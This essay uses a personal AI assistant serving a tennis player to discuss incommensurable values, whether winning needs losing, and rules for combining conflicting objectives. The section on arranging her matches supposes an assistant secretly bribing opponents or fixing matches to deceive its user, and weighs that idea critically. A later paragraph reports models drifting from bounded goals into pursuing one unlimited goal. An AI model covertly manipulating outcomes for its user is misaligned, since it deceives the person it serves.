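A conflict that can't be removed may still be easy to decide. A woman who misses a party to sit with her dying father loses something, but she doesn't find the choice difficult. In other conflicts, a person can compare two options for months without finding either better.

Ruth Chang, a philosopher at Oxford, argues in *Hard Choices* that the lack of a common unit isn't what makes choices hard. She calls two things *incommensurable* when no common unit measures them both. (Some philosophers use the word only when neither thing is better and they aren't equally good.) For example, no unit exists in which the intellectual satisfaction of a career in philosophy is 1.18 times the financial security of a career in law. But no unit measures both a slice of apple pie and a lifetime's achievement either, and it is obvious which contributes more to a person's life.

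Her own explanation starts from what she calls the *small-improvement argument*. Suppose you are choosing between apple pie (*A*) and lemon sorbet (*B*), and all that matters is which tastes better to you now. Call the same pie with whipped cream *A⁺*.

1. You taste both, and neither *A* nor *B* tastes better to you.
2. You add the cream, and *A⁺* tastes better to you than *A*.
3. You compare again, and *A⁺* still doesn't taste better to you than *B*.
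4. If *A* and *B* were equally good, anything better than *A* would also be better than *B*. So *A⁺* would be better than *B*, which contradicts step 3. Therefore *A* and *B* are not equally good.
5. So *A* is not better than *B*, not worse than *B* and not equal to *B*.

Chang uses desserts because you are the authority on what tastes better to you, so you can't easily blame the difficulty on missing information. She thinks careers can have the same structure. A slightly higher salary improves the job in law but need not make it better than the job in philosophy.

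Chang says that such options are *on a par*, meaning that they are comparable, although neither is better and they aren't equally good. Options tend to be on a par when they are very different in kind but about as good overall. The plain pie and the pie with cream are both on a par with the sorbet, even though the pie with cream is better than the plain pie. That would be impossible if both pies were exactly as good as the sorbet.

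Not everyone accepts this, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes several rival explanations. One is that the options have an ordinary ranking but we don't know enough to see it. Another, defended by John Broome, is that "better than" is vague in the way "bald" is, so it is indeterminate which of the ordinary relations holds. The encyclopedia also reports many counterexamples to a principle central to Broome's argument. Chang objects that if the matter were indeterminate you could settle it arbitrarily, and she doesn't think that captures what is hard about choosing a career.

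The small-improvement argument also leaves open whether the two options can be compared at all. Chang argues that they can, using the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo as her example. She imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, running from Michelangelo down to one who is clearly less creative than Mozart and therefore comparable with him. Chang claims that one small difference can't make comparable things incomparable, so Mozart must be comparable with every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo. *Parity and Comparability* (2016) objects that this claim about small differences may assume what she is trying to prove. The case for parity is therefore less secure than the case against treating every hard choice as a tie.

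### What parity means for an assistant

If some options are on a par, there may be no best one for an assistant to find. The assistant also can't represent the person's judgements with a single score. Suppose it gives each dessert a score *u*. The pie with cream is better than the plain pie, so *u(A⁺)* must be higher than *u(A)*. Neither pie is better or worse than the sorbet, so *u(A)* = *u(B)* and *u(A⁺)* = *u(B)*. But then *u(A⁺)* = *u(A)*, which is a contradiction. A single score works only if, for every pair of options, one is better or the two are equally good.

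*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) makes that assumption. It models a person's value system by giving each value a weight and adding up the results. The algorithm learns from comparisons in which the person either prefers one course of action or is indifferent. Someone judging the three desserts would have to answer "indifferent" whenever the sorbet was one of the pair, and would prefer the pie with cream to the plain pie. No set of weights fits all three answers exactly.

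An assistant that treats parity as equality will make two kinds of mistake. It will give small improvements too much influence. If it thinks law and philosophy are exactly tied for its user, a law firm could decide her career by offering a free laptop. It could also make a series of swaps that leaves her worse off. Suppose she has pie with cream. The assistant swaps it for sorbet, which is no worse, and then swaps the sorbet for plain pie, which is no worse than the sorbet but worse than the pie with cream. To avoid this, the assistant has to remember what she gave up, not just check each swap separately. It can still help by ruling out any option that is worse than another, such as plain pie when pie with cream is available.

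In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang says that some sophisticated AI systems allow for uncertainty, incomparability and indeterminacy, but that current designs make no room for parity. She thinks the relation between the options can make a coin flip permissible in those three cases, but never when the options are on a par. In an interview with Cherwell (*Ruth Chang*, 2026), she proposes teaching AI systems to recognise hard choices and present them to people, which she admits will be expensive. The interviewer suggests that a system without this ability would go wrong only in hard cases. Chang compares such a system to well-meaning parents who choose your career, your spouse and your city. None of their choices need be bad, but if you always follow them, you become the person they wanted you to be.

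She thinks people can settle these cases by committing to one option. When the reasons that come from the world favour neither side, a person can put her will behind some feature of one option and so create a new reason to choose it. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* gives her example of choosing a partner. Harry may be on a par with Tom and Dick, but committing to Harry makes him the best person to spend your life with.

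Chang thinks people can create reasons by an act of will, but only when their other reasons don't settle the choice, so nobody can will herself a reason to commit murder. She also thinks it can be rational to *drift* into an option without committing to it, for instance by going to law school because it is the easiest path. That makes her ban on coin flips look rather strict, especially as she says that choosing a toaster can be a hard choice in her sense. If you may drift into buying a toaster, you can presumably let your assistant pick one. It matters more that the assistant hands the choice back to you when the choice will shape what sort of person you become.

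Chang also says that machines can't make commitments. She may be right, but her proposal doesn't depend on it. Even if an assistant could commit to philosophy on its user's behalf, the commitment would be the assistant's, and the user would still be undecided.

Committing to one career settles the choice but doesn't remove the conflict. If someone choosing between philosophy and law commits to philosophy, she has more reason to be a philosopher than a lawyer, but she still doesn't have a lawyer's salary. A capable assistant could easily make up the money, but it couldn't also give her the life of someone who had devoted herself entirely to the law.

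## Can there be a thrill of victory without an agony of defeat?

The tennis player wants to play matches she could lose, but she doesn't want to lose. How much an assistant can help her depends on how much defeat the thrill of victory requires.

"There is no thrill of victory without the agony of defeat" could mean that winning feels good only by contrast with past defeats, in which case she has to lose sometimes. It could mean that winning feels good only if she might have lost, in which case a lucky player could have the thrill for a whole career without the agony. Or it could mean that defeat has to hurt, because nobody can care about winning without suffering when they lose. If defeat doesn't have to hurt, the assistant could leave her results alone and help her take them better.

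### Does winning feel good only after losing?

George Orwell suggested in 1943 that people can't describe happiness, and perhaps can't imagine it, except as relief from effort or pain. He noted that Dickens could make a poor family happy with a roast goose, but the inhabitants of fictional utopias never seem cheerful. In *Serious Stories*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky accepts that people adjust to what they have, so someone who remembers starving enjoys a loaf of bread more than someone who has only ever eaten cake. But he doubts that all minds must work like this. The brain has separate circuits for positive and negative feedback, and people with congenital analgesia are born unable to feel pain. He has never heard of small pleasures becoming unbearable to them. He guesses that a mind could enjoy every goose as much as a starving person would, without ever having starved.

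Yudkowsky admits that such questions begin to exceed his understanding. The medical example is also weaker than it looks, because it concerns physical pain. A person who can't feel a burn can still be upset about losing at chess, so we can't infer from the condition whether someone who had never lost at anything would enjoy winning.

Experiments on ordinary people suggest that contrast does matter, but that the contrast can be with something that never happened. In *Decision Affect Theory*, Mellers, Schwartz and colleagues (1997) had students play gambles on a computer. A pointer spun over a pie chart and stopped at an amount of money, and students rated how they felt about the result from −50 (extremely disappointed) to 50 (extremely elated). In an experiment with 47 people, the average rating for winning $8 was 26 when the other possible result was losing $32, but 0 when it was winning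 $32. The average rating for losing $8 was 3, or very slightly pleased, when the other possible result was losing $32, but −26 when it was winning $32.

Seeing that they might have lost $32 was enough to make the students glad they hadn't. If tennis works the same way, a player can compare her victory with the defeat she avoided that afternoon, and she doesn't need earlier defeats for comparison. Every student had lost at something before, however, so the results can't rule out that some experience of losing is necessary. If it is, an ordinary childhood probably provides enough, and the assistant needn't arrange more.

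### Does winning need a real chance of losing?

Mellers and colleagues' other experiment, with 67 students, varied how likely each result was. Students rated a $56.70 win at 46 on average when they had a 9% chance of winning, and at 36 when they had a 94% chance. They rated an unlikely loss of $56.70 at −45 and a likely one at −35. An unexpected win of $5.40 pleased people more than an expected win of $9.70.

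Their explanation, which they call decision affect theory, adds two things together. Suppose *a* happens and *b* could have happened instead. Leaving out the constants that convert feelings into ratings, the feeling is

*uₐ* + (1 − *sₐ*) × *g*(*uₐ* − *u_b*)

where *uₐ* and *u_b* are how much the person values each result, *sₐ* is how likely they thought *a* was, and *g* is positive if *a* is the better result and negative if it is the worse one. If *a* was certain, then *sₐ* = 1 and the second part vanishes. The person still enjoys the result itself, but gets no extra pleasure from having escaped something worse.

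In the experiment, the loss of pleasure from near-certainty was modest, at 10 points out of 46. But money is worth having however you get it, whereas a trophy that you were bound to win may be worth very little to you. So near-certainty could easily spoil a tennis match more than it spoiled these gambles. (The gambles were also less real than the students thought. The experimenters told them the wins and losses would count, then paid everyone $6.)

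Much of the excitement of a match comes before the result. *Suspense and Surprise* (Ely, Frankel and Kamenica, 2015) models this excitement mathematically. In the model, a moment has more suspense when the audience's beliefs could be about to change a lot, as measured by the variance of their next beliefs. It has more surprise when their beliefs have just changed a lot.

Take a single contest whose result arrives all at once, and suppose the player believes she will win with probability *p*. With probability *p* her belief rises to 1, which is a change of 1 − *p*. With probability 1 − *p* it falls to 0, which is a change of *p*. The average squared change is therefore

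*p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*² = *p*(1 − *p*)

This is 0.25 at even odds, 0.09 if she has a 90% chance of winning, and zero if victory is certain. The full formula also counts her belief that she will lose, which doubles these numbers. It then applies a function that makes large amounts of suspense count for proportionally less. In the simplest version this function is a square root, so a contest she has a 90% chance of winning has 60% as much suspense as an even one, instead of 36%.

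Longer contests can be more suspenseful. Ely and colleagues compare the two men's semifinals at the 2011 US Open. Federer had several match points against Djokovic and still lost, while Nadal dominated Murray from the start, so the first match had much more suspense. In the square-root version of the model, a contest that settles the same uncertainty evenly over *T* stages has √*T* times as much total suspense as one that settles it in a single stage. A three-stage contest of this kind that she has a 90% chance of winning would then have slightly more suspense than one toss of a fair coin. Real sports can't spread the uncertainty so evenly, but an assistant could still make her a strong favourite and look for a format that keeps the match exciting. If she knows she will win, no format can create suspense, because there is no uncertainty to spread.

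Some evidence supports the model. *Expectations about future learning influence moment-to-moment feelings of suspense* (2021) used a task based on blackjack, and its results supported Ely and colleagues' definition. In *Unscripted Drama*, Buraimo, Forrest and colleagues (2020) analysed almost 50,000 minutes of television audience data for English Premier League football and found that suspense and surprise partly explained how many people were watching. Neither study was about athletes, who may be too busy playing to feel what a spectator feels.

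Suspense in this model depends only on what the player believes. If the assistant has secretly bribed her opponent but she thinks the match is even, she will feel as much suspense as if it were. So the thrill requires only that she believe she could lose. But she also values real competition, which requires a real chance of defeat.

### Does defeat have to hurt?

The thrill of victory may depend on the agony of defeat because suspense needs something at stake. Ely and colleagues say that someone who doesn't care about the outcome has little scope for suspense. They add that the stakes can also be too high, since people waiting for news of a surgery aren't in the mood for entertainment. So the tennis player has to care whether she wins. But she can care a great deal, and try as hard as she can, without being miserable for a week after losing.

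Olympic medallists are a good test, because everyone who wins silver or bronze has failed to win gold. In *When less is more* (1995), Medvec, Madey and Gilovich studied medallists' emotional reactions at the 1992 Summer Olympics, using a scale from 1 ("agony") to 10 ("ecstasy"). Just after their events, bronze medallists averaged 7.1 and silver medallists 4.8. On the medal stand, the averages were 5.7 and 4.3. They suggested that a silver medallist thinks about how she nearly won gold, while a bronze medallist thinks about how she nearly missed a medal.

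The finding has held up fairly well. Hedgcock, Luangrath and Webster (2021), in *Counterfactual Thinking and Facial Expressions Among Olympic Medalists*, repeated the comparison using software to code expressions in photographs from the 2000 to 2016 Games. The photographs showed 413 athletes from 67 countries, and bronze medallists again looked happier than silver medallists (Luangrath and Hedgcock, 2024, *For many Olympic medalists, silver stings more than bronze*). FORRT's online atlas of replications, in its entry *When less is more*, lists the 2021 study as the only replication and counts it as successful. Scientific American's *Why bronze medalists are happier than silver winners* describes another study, in which gold and bronze medallists were more likely than silver medallists to show the kind of smile that scientists associate with real enjoyment.

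Expectations matter as well. Hedgcock and colleagues compared the results with *Sports Illustrated*'s predictions and found that athletes who did better than predicted were more likely to smile, whatever medal they won. The gymnast McKayla Maroney, whose grim face on the podium in 2012 became famous, won silver in an event that the magazine had predicted she would win easily.

None of these studies measured feelings directly, and people can smile for the cameras. There is also a simpler explanation in knockout sports, where the silver medallist has usually just lost a match and the bronze medallist has often just won one. Even so, many bronze medallists looked pleased after trying and failing to win at the highest level of their sport, and it is hard to believe that they didn't care about winning.

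Another defence of pain is that it is valuable when people choose it. In The Guardian's *Hedonism is overrated*, the psychologist Paul Bloom argues against the view that people put up with suffering only to get some later pleasure. One of his examples, from the economist George Loewenstein, is serious mountaineering. Climbers' diaries describe cold, exhaustion, hunger, fear, and days of boredom in a small smelly tent, and it isn't obvious what pleasure could make up for all that.

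I think this is good evidence that people want difficulty, and weaker evidence that they want pain. Climbers buy the warmest gloves they can find, but few would accept a helicopter ride to the top instead of the climb. They seem to want the climb to be hard, but would happily avoid frostbite. Some people surely want the suffering itself, perhaps because it proves something to them, so an assistant would have to ask which kind of climber it was working for. Similarly, Yudkowsky suggests that stories may need only striving, although writers' manuals say they need pain or disaster.

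Even if defeat didn't hurt, it could still be bad. In *Asymmetries and Ill-Being*, Mathison (2018) argues that if achievement makes a life go better, there is an opposite, "anti-achievement", that in itself makes a life go worse. On that view, someone who fails at her life's project and feels fine about it has still suffered a misfortune. The tennis player also values winning itself, so an assistant could remove all the agony and still leave her with a defeat she didn't want.

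### How often can she afford to lose?

Suppose defeat hurts the tennis player twice as much as victory pleases her. Call the pleasure 1 and the pain 2. If she wins with probability *p*, her average feeling after a match is

*p* − 2(1 − *p*) = 3*p* − 2

which is zero at *p* = 2/3. If she wins less often than that, her matches make her unhappier on average. At *p* = 2/3 the variance is 0.22, not far below the maximum of 0.25, so she can break even without giving up much suspense. More generally, if defeat hurts *r* times as much as victory pleases, she breaks even at *p* = *r*/(1 + *r*).

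We can replace the assumed ratio with one measured in football supporters. Dolton and MacKerron's preliminary discussion paper, *Is Football a Matter of Life and Death* (2018), analyses about 2.1 million responses from 32,201 users of Mappiness, an app that asks people at random moments how happy they are. The analysis uses a happiness scale from 0 to 100. Dolton and MacKerron counted users as supporters if they were within 500 metres of a football stadium on a match day and said they were at a match, and guessed each supporter's team from the matches they attended. They then estimated how far each result moved supporters from their usual happiness, after allowing for the time of day, who they were with and what they were doing.

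In the first hour after a match, a win raised happiness by 3.9 points and a loss lowered it by 7.8, almost exactly twice as much. A draw lowered it by 3.2, but the table omits draws because tennis has none. The last three columns are calculated from the reported effects.

| Supporters | After a win | After a loss | Ratio | Break-even *p* | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, first hour | +3.9 | −7.8 | 2.0 | 0.67 | 0.22 |
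| All, first five hours added up | +9.9 | −17.8 | 1.8 | 0.64 | 0.23 |
| Win expected, first hour | +3.1 | −10.0 | 3.3 | 0.77 | 0.18 |
| Win not expected, first hour | +7.0 | −6.3 | 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| At the stadium, first hour | +9.8 | −14.0 | 1.4 | 0.59 | 0.24 |

Dolton and MacKerron write that the harm of a defeat may add up to around four times the benefit of a win. Their own hourly figures don't support this, since the total harm over the first five hours is 1.8 times the total benefit. The ratio gets close to four if you count three hours after a defeat but only one after a win. The estimates are also imprecise enough that the true first-hour ratio could be well below two or above three. MacKerron and Dolton's *Mappiness*, a later version of the work, covers matches from 2010 to 2017 and still describes its evidence that losses weigh more than gains as preliminary.

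The rows for expected and unexpected wins are the most useful to an assistant. When supporters expected to win, meaning that the betting odds made a win at least as likely as a loss, a defeat hurt more than three times as much as a win pleased them. When they didn't expect to win, a win pleased them slightly more than a defeat hurt. This fits Mellers and colleagues' results. *Surprise* (2012), a later paper on the same theory, also offers an explanation of why a gain can please more than a comparable loss hurts.

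So if the tennis player is made a favourite, she loses less often, but each defeat hurts more. If she felt as these supporters did, a favourite who won two-thirds of her matches would average −1.3 points per match, and an underdog who won 40% would average −0.9. That difference is much too small to rely on, but it suggests that easier opponents might not make her any happier.

These results also don't show that football is bad for supporters overall. University of Sussex's *Football makes fans less happy* quotes MacKerron saying that the average match seems overwhelmingly negative for people's happiness from moment to moment. But supporters at the stadium were 7.9 points happier in the hour before the match. If we count that hour as well as the hour afterwards, their team needs to win only about a quarter of its matches for them to break even. Dolton and MacKerron also point out that the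 app may miss the best moments, because people don't answer their phones while celebrating a goal. And supporters may get things from football that an hourly rating doesn't record, such as belonging to a group. Someone who follows a bad team for forty years out of loyalty to her home town isn't necessarily making a mistake.

Suspense can change the answer too. Suppose the tennis player enjoys suspense, and its worth to her is *k* times the variance. Her average enjoyment of a match is then

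3*p* − 2 + *k* × *p*(1 − *p*)

If *k* is 6, a certain victory and an even match are each worth 1 to her. She would enjoy tennis most at *p* = 3/4, losing one match in four, where a match is worth 1.375. But if *k* is 3 or less, she would enjoy certain victory most. An assistant that maximised her enjoyment would then never give her a real match, although she values real competition for its own sake.

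### Four ways to arrange her matches

The most obvious option is to give her fair contests and choose her opponents carefully. She keeps everything she values about competition but gives up any guarantee of winning. If her chance of winning each match is 2/3, her chance of winning all of twenty matches is about 1 in 3,300. If it is 9/10, her chance of winning them all is about 1 in 8.

Fair contests have another limit once other players have assistants too. Every match has one winner and one loser, so players win half their matches on average and can't all win two-thirds. If defeat hurts everyone twice as much as victory pleases them, each match leaves the two players worse off in total, unless they get enough from playing to make up for it. Her assistant can match her with weaker opponents, but then those opponents lose more often.

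The assistant could instead fix her matches secretly. This gives up real victory, and it may not even spare her the defeats. Suppose she believes she has a 2/3 chance of winning each match, and thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the assistant is fixing them so that she always wins. Each victory is 1.5 times as likely if the matches are fixed as if they aren't. After seventeen victories in a row, she should think it about as likely as not that they are fixed, and the suspense will be fading. To keep her fooled, the assistant has to make her lose about as often as she would have lost anyway, or else interfere with her ability to notice. If it makes her lose, it gains only the power to choose which matches she loses, so that she loses in a minor tournament, for example, rather than in an important final.

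If she knew about the fixing and agreed to it, nobody would be deceiving her, but she would have no suspense. She could ask the assistant to fix a few matches without telling her which, but then she would wonder whether each victory was real.

Artificial opponents solve some of these problems. A robot with a set level of skill could give her a match she might lose, and no other person would lose when she won. Everyone could win two-thirds of their matches if their opponents were machines. But the robot has to keep to its level, because if it starts missing easy shots whenever she falls behind, the match is fixed again.

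A tennis player who plays an artificial opponent gives up beating another person, which may be most of what she wants. Machines have been able to beat the world chess champion since 1997, and players can set a chess program to any strength they like, but they still travel to tournaments to play each other. A title also requires other people who wanted to win it. An artificial opponent suits someone who loves the difficulty of tennis better than someone who loves the rivalry. Most players probably love both, and could practise against the machine on weekdays and play their friends on Saturdays.

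The last option is to make defeat less painful. If the tennis player's ratio fell from 2 to 1/2, she would break even with one win in three, and she could enter much harder tournaments. Some ways of doing this are ordinary. Luangrath and Hedgcock recommend taking pride in a job well done, without comparing it with other people's results or your own expectations. A good coach already does something like this, and so does a friend who takes you out to dinner after you lose. Stronger methods, such as a drug that dulls disappointment, raise the question of whether the assistant may alter what the player feels or wants.

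A drug that removed her disappointment might do so by removing her wish to win, which would leave her with nothing at stake and little suspense. Reducing the pain without reducing the wish should be possible up to a point, since many good players already manage it. Yudkowsky prefers a similar compromise for suffering in general, which he calls the "path of courage". We would get rid of the pain that destroys people and make people stronger, so that they could still suffer heartbreak without being destroyed by it. He isn't sure about this, and wonders whether he likes the idea only because it is a smaller change than abolishing pain. Under this compromise, the tennis player would still hate losing on Saturday night but would no longer dread the next match by Monday.

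### Games when nothing needs doing

All four options assume that tennis is worth playing in a world where an assistant can do anything useful better than she can. The philosopher Bernard Suits defended a strong version of that assumption in *The Grasshopper* (1978). He defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". In golf, for example, the easiest way to get the ball into the hole would be to carry it there and drop it in. The rules forbid this, and golfers accept the rules because without them there would be no golf.

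This definition explains why greater capability doesn't help. An assistant could put the ball in the hole instantly, but that wouldn't be golf, and the golfer wanted to play golf. The definition also explains what goes wrong in a fixed match. Suits calls someone who follows the rules without trying to win a "trifler". A bribed opponent is a trifler, so nobody is really competing with the tennis player, even though she is doing everything right. The definition doesn't require failure to hurt, but it does require the player to make an attempt, and it is hard to see how anyone could attempt something she knew she couldn't fail at.

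Suits then imagined a utopia in which machines do all the work and everyone has whatever they need. He argued that playing games would be the only thing left to do. Someone there who missed carpentry and built a house by hand, although he could have had one at once, would be playing a game, because he would be choosing an inefficient method for the sake of using it. Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) considers what purposes people would still have in a similar world, where technology can do every task better than they can. One of his answers is *artificial purpose*. People can take up goals that require their own effort, as golfers do, and no machine can achieve these goals for them.

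It is less clear whether this would be enough. Suits's Grasshopper worries that people who became convinced they were only playing games might decide their lives weren't worth living, and might then start persuading themselves that the handmade houses were really needed. But most tennis players seem untroubled by knowing that nothing important depends on whether a ball lands inside a line, and they care about it anyway.

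It could trouble other people much more. Suppose a surgeon loves her work because it is difficult and her patients would die without her. Once assistants can operate better than she can, one could build her a perfect simulator, with real difficulty and a real chance of failure. She might enjoy it and become very good at it. But no patient would need her, and the assistant could change that only by withholding its help from patients.

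## How can several conflicting values be turned into one decision?

Suppose the tennis player's assistant has drawn up three plans for her next year. She values both achievement and calm, and the assistant scores each plan from 0 to 10 on how well it would satisfy each value.

| Plan | Achievement | Calm |
|---|---|---|
| A: tour full time | 10 | 1 |
| B: play at the local club | 1 | 10 |
| C: enter regional tournaments for half the year | 5 | 5 |

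The two values conflict because no plan scores 10 on both. She can live only one of these years, so the assistant has to use the three pairs of scores to choose one plan.

Vamplew, Dazeley and colleagues (2018), in *Human-aligned artificial intelligence is a multiobjective problem*, found that the ethical, legal and safety frameworks proposed for constraining AI systems all require decisions to take account of several factors that may conflict. Vamplew and Foale (2021) argued that AI research should use vector-valued rewards, which have a separate number for each objective. They were replying to the hypothesis that maximising a single reward is enough to produce intelligence.

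A list of scores, one for each value, keeps information that a total loses. If we know only that a plan scores 11 in total, we can't tell whether it offers a year of achievement or a year of calm. But the assistant still needs a rule for choosing a plan from those scores.

### Removing plans that are plainly worse

The assistant can rule out some plans without deciding how achievement compares with calm. One plan *dominates* another if it scores at least as high on every value and higher on at least one. A plan is *Pareto-optimal* if no available plan dominates it. If the assistant had also found a plan D that scored (4, 4), it could drop D, because C scores higher on both values. Plans A, B and C are all Pareto-optimal, because switching from any one of them to another loses some achievement or some calm.

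Removing dominated plans is safe as long as the scores are right, but it helps less as the list of values grows. If scores on different values were unrelated, the chance that one of two random plans dominated the other would be 1 in 2 with two values and 1 in 512 with ten. A person with ten values may therefore have thousands of Pareto-optimal plans, so the assistant needs another rule to choose among them.

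### Adding up the scores

The usual rule is a *weighted sum*. The assistant multiplies each score by a fixed weight and adds the results. Let *w* be the weight on achievement, between 0 and 1, and let 1 − *w* be the weight on calm. The totals are

A: 10*w* + (1 − *w*) = 1 + 9*w*
B: *w* + 10(1 − *w*) = 10 − 9*w*
C: 5*w* + 5(1 − *w*) = 5

The totals for A and B always add up to 11, so the higher of the two is at least 5.5. C always gets 5, so no choice of weights will pick it, even if it is the option she wants. As *w* rises past 1/2, the assistant's advice jumps from a quiet year at the club to a full-time tour.

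This happens because C lies slightly inside the straight line from A to B, whose midpoint is (5.5, 5.5). If C scored (6, 6), it would lie outside the line and have the highest weighted sum for any *w* between 4/9 and 5/9. Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* that weighted sums cannot select options in the parts of the Pareto-optimal set that curve inwards.

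A defender of weighted sums could say that C deserves to lose. If the assistant tossed a coin between A and B, she would get 5.5 on each value on average, which beats C on both. But she would still live through only one of the two years, and a year of touring isn't any calmer because the coin might have landed the other way. (She could also alternate between A and B, if her values allow it.)

### Using the worst score or the product

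Two other simple rules do pick C. The *worst-score rule* ranks each plan by its lowest score, which is 1 for A, 1 for B and 5 for C. The *product rule* multiplies each plan's scores, which gives 10 for A, 10 for B and 25 for C.

The two rules can pick different plans. Suppose the assistant finds a plan E that scores (4, 10). The worst-score rule still picks C, because C's lowest score is 5 and E's is 4, but the product rule picks E, by 40 to 25. Choosing C gives up five points of calm for one point of achievement, which most people would probably think a bad trade.

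Each rule also assumes something different about how her values compare. A weighted sum assumes a fixed exchange rate, so a point of calm is worth the same amount of achievement whether she has plenty of calm or almost none. But the decision doesn't depend on where the assistant puts the zero on each scale, and if the assistant changes the units, it can adjust the weights to match.

The worst-score rule needs no exchange rate, but it assumes that a 5 for calm is as good as a 5 for achievement. If the assistant had scored calm out of 100, A would be (10, 10), B (1, 100) and C (5, 50), and the rule would pick A, even though the three years are the same. Before using this rule, the assistant would have to find out which levels of calm and achievement are equally good, perhaps by asking her which shortfall she would fix first.

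Multiplying the scores avoids that problem. With calm out of 100, the products are 100, 100 and 250, so C still wins. But the result depends on where zero is. If the assistant had started both original scales 20 points lower, A would score (30, 21) and C would score (25, 25), and A would win by 630 to 625. The rule also fails with negative scores, because two negative scores multiply to a positive number. The rule makes most sense if zero means a year so bad for one value that nothing else could make up for it, because a single zero makes the whole product zero.

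The worst-score rule is awkward for machine learning, because small improvements to any score but the lowest don't change the result. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) points out that almost any such rule has a smooth version, which a system can learn more easily. A smooth worst-score rule can average the scores, giving each score *s* a weight proportional to *e*^(−*αs*), so that low scores count for more. The larger *α* is, the more they count. When *α* is 0, this is an ordinary average, and A beats C by 5.5 to 5. C wins once *α* is above about 0.025.

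However, raising *α* too far can make the smooth rule prefer a dominated plan. When *α* is 1, plan A gets 1.00, while a plan that scored (3, 1) would get 1.24, even though A dominates it. This happens because A's high score for achievement has almost no weight. An assistant that uses a rule like this should remove dominated plans first.

### Minimums and limits

The assistant can also set a minimum for one value and then maximise another. *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important*, a post about reinforcement learning with several objectives, lists this among the ways to combine them. If the tennis player insists on at least 4 for calm, plan A is ruled out, and the assistant chooses C because it scores higher than B on achievement. If she insists on 6, only B qualifies, and if she accepts 1, the assistant chooses A. Her plan for the year depends on this minimum,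 so the assistant should find out how sure she is of it. It also needs a fallback in case no plan meets her minimums, since none of the three gives her 6 on both values.

A minimum can seem arbitrary for something like calm, because a plan scoring 3.9 is hardly different from one scoring 4. A minimum works better for values on which she won't bargain at all. Under a weighted sum, enough trophies would outweigh bribing one opponent. Bao and colleagues object that a high score on one objective can hide a critical violation of another, and they want strict priorities or constraints where some values must come first. *Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) uses "boundary trading" for the mistake of treating a value that should be a firm constraint as a weight to trade against others.

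That paper also claims that systems based on optimisation cannot respond to norms at all, which seems too strong if it covers every kind of planner. An assistant can reject every plan that involves bribery and then optimise fully among the rest. Optimisation doesn't rule out such a filter, though the filter is only as good as the assistant's ability to recognise a bribe.

Absolute limits are also a problem when risk is involved. If the tennis player's safety always came first, she could never drive to a tournament, because every journey carries a small chance of a crash. So the assistant has to allow some risk, say one in a million, and choosing that number means trading off safety against tennis.

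Some goals have a maximum instead. Eight hours of sleep may be better for her than five, but fourteen are not better than eight. A goal is *bounded* if more of the good stops helping beyond some point. For some bounded goals, such as body temperature, going past that point does harm.

Bounded goals can make a conflict disappear. Suppose 5 is enough for her on both values, and she doesn't care about achievement or calm beyond that. The assistant should then lower every score above 5 to 5. Plan A becomes (5, 1), B becomes (1, 5) and C is still (5, 5), so C dominates both. The conflict existed only because the plans were scored as if she always wanted more. But if she wants to be the best player in the country, 5 isn't enough, and an assistant that limited her ambition to make its own task easier wouldn't be serving her values.

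Limits also make it less dangerous to leave a value off the list, because an assistant that has reached them has no reason to take resources from the missing value. *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, a forum post, criticises the proposal to create general intelligence by maximising one simple reward, and compares the result to the imaginary AI that turns everything into paperclips. It proposes adding rewards for other objectives. That should help, but each added reward needs its own limit, or the assistant may pursue whichever reward is easiest to increase.

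Telling a language model that its goals are bounded may not be enough. In 2025, researchers gave models long tasks in simple text simulations. The models had to keep a quantity near a target, or balance several goals that brought diminishing returns. The rewards they saw at each step reflected these goals, so too much of a bounded good scored badly. The models clearly understood the goals and often acted sensibly for many steps. Then some began to act as if they had a single unlimited goal, and they usually didn't recover. This happened well before the record of the task filled the space available to the model. Newer models may do better, but a lifelong assistant would have to keep balancing goals for far longer than these tests lasted.

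### Training language models on several objectives

Developers have a similar problem when they train a language model to be both helpful and harmless. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026), a survey of such training, gives helpfulness, honesty and safety as examples of what developers want. The objectives in this work are mostly qualities of answers rather than the values of one person's life, so a model that balances them perfectly may still be unable to help decide whether a particular tennis player should go on tour. The methods are relevant because they have to combine several scores and developers have tested them on data where the objectives conflict.

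Many of these methods start from *direct preference optimisation*. Like reinforcement learning from human feedback, it uses pairs of answers with the better one marked, but it needs no second model to predict people's choices. Training makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one. With two objectives, each can favour a different answer in the same pair, so they push the model in opposite directions. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 92,858 examples in which people had compared two summaries of a Reddit post. One objective was quality, as judged by people, and the other was conciseness, which favoured the shorter summary. In 60% of the examples, people judged the longer summary to be better.

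Their algorithm is easiest to follow with some terms from machine learning. A *loss* is a number that is high when the model does badly on an objective. The *gradient* of a loss is the direction in which changing the model's parameters would increase it fastest, so training moves the parameters the opposite way. The gradients of two losses conflict when a step that reduces one loss as fast as possible increases the other. The user supplies the weights *w₁* and *w₂*, which add up to 1, and the algorithm then repeats these steps:

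1. Take a small batch of examples and calculate the gradients *g₁* and *g₂* of the two losses.
2. Form the weighted gradient *g₀* = *w₁g₁* + *w₂g₂*.
3. Find shares *p₁* and *p₂*, adding up to 1, for a correction *G* = *p₁g₁* + *p₂g₂*. The best shares make *G*·*g₀* + *c*‖*g₀*‖‖*G*‖ as small as possible, where ‖ ‖ means length and *c* is a number below 1 that sets the size of the correction. This favours the objective that *g₀* neglects.
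4. Reduce *p₁* to *w₁* if it is larger than *w₁*, and do the same with *p₂* and *w₂*.
5. Work out *G* again from the new shares, scale it to the length *c*‖*g₀*‖, and add it to *g₀*.
6. Move the parameters a small step in the direction opposite to the result.

Most of this comes from an earlier method called conflict-averse gradient descent. Chen and colleagues replaced its equal weights with the user's weights and added step 4, which they call clipping.

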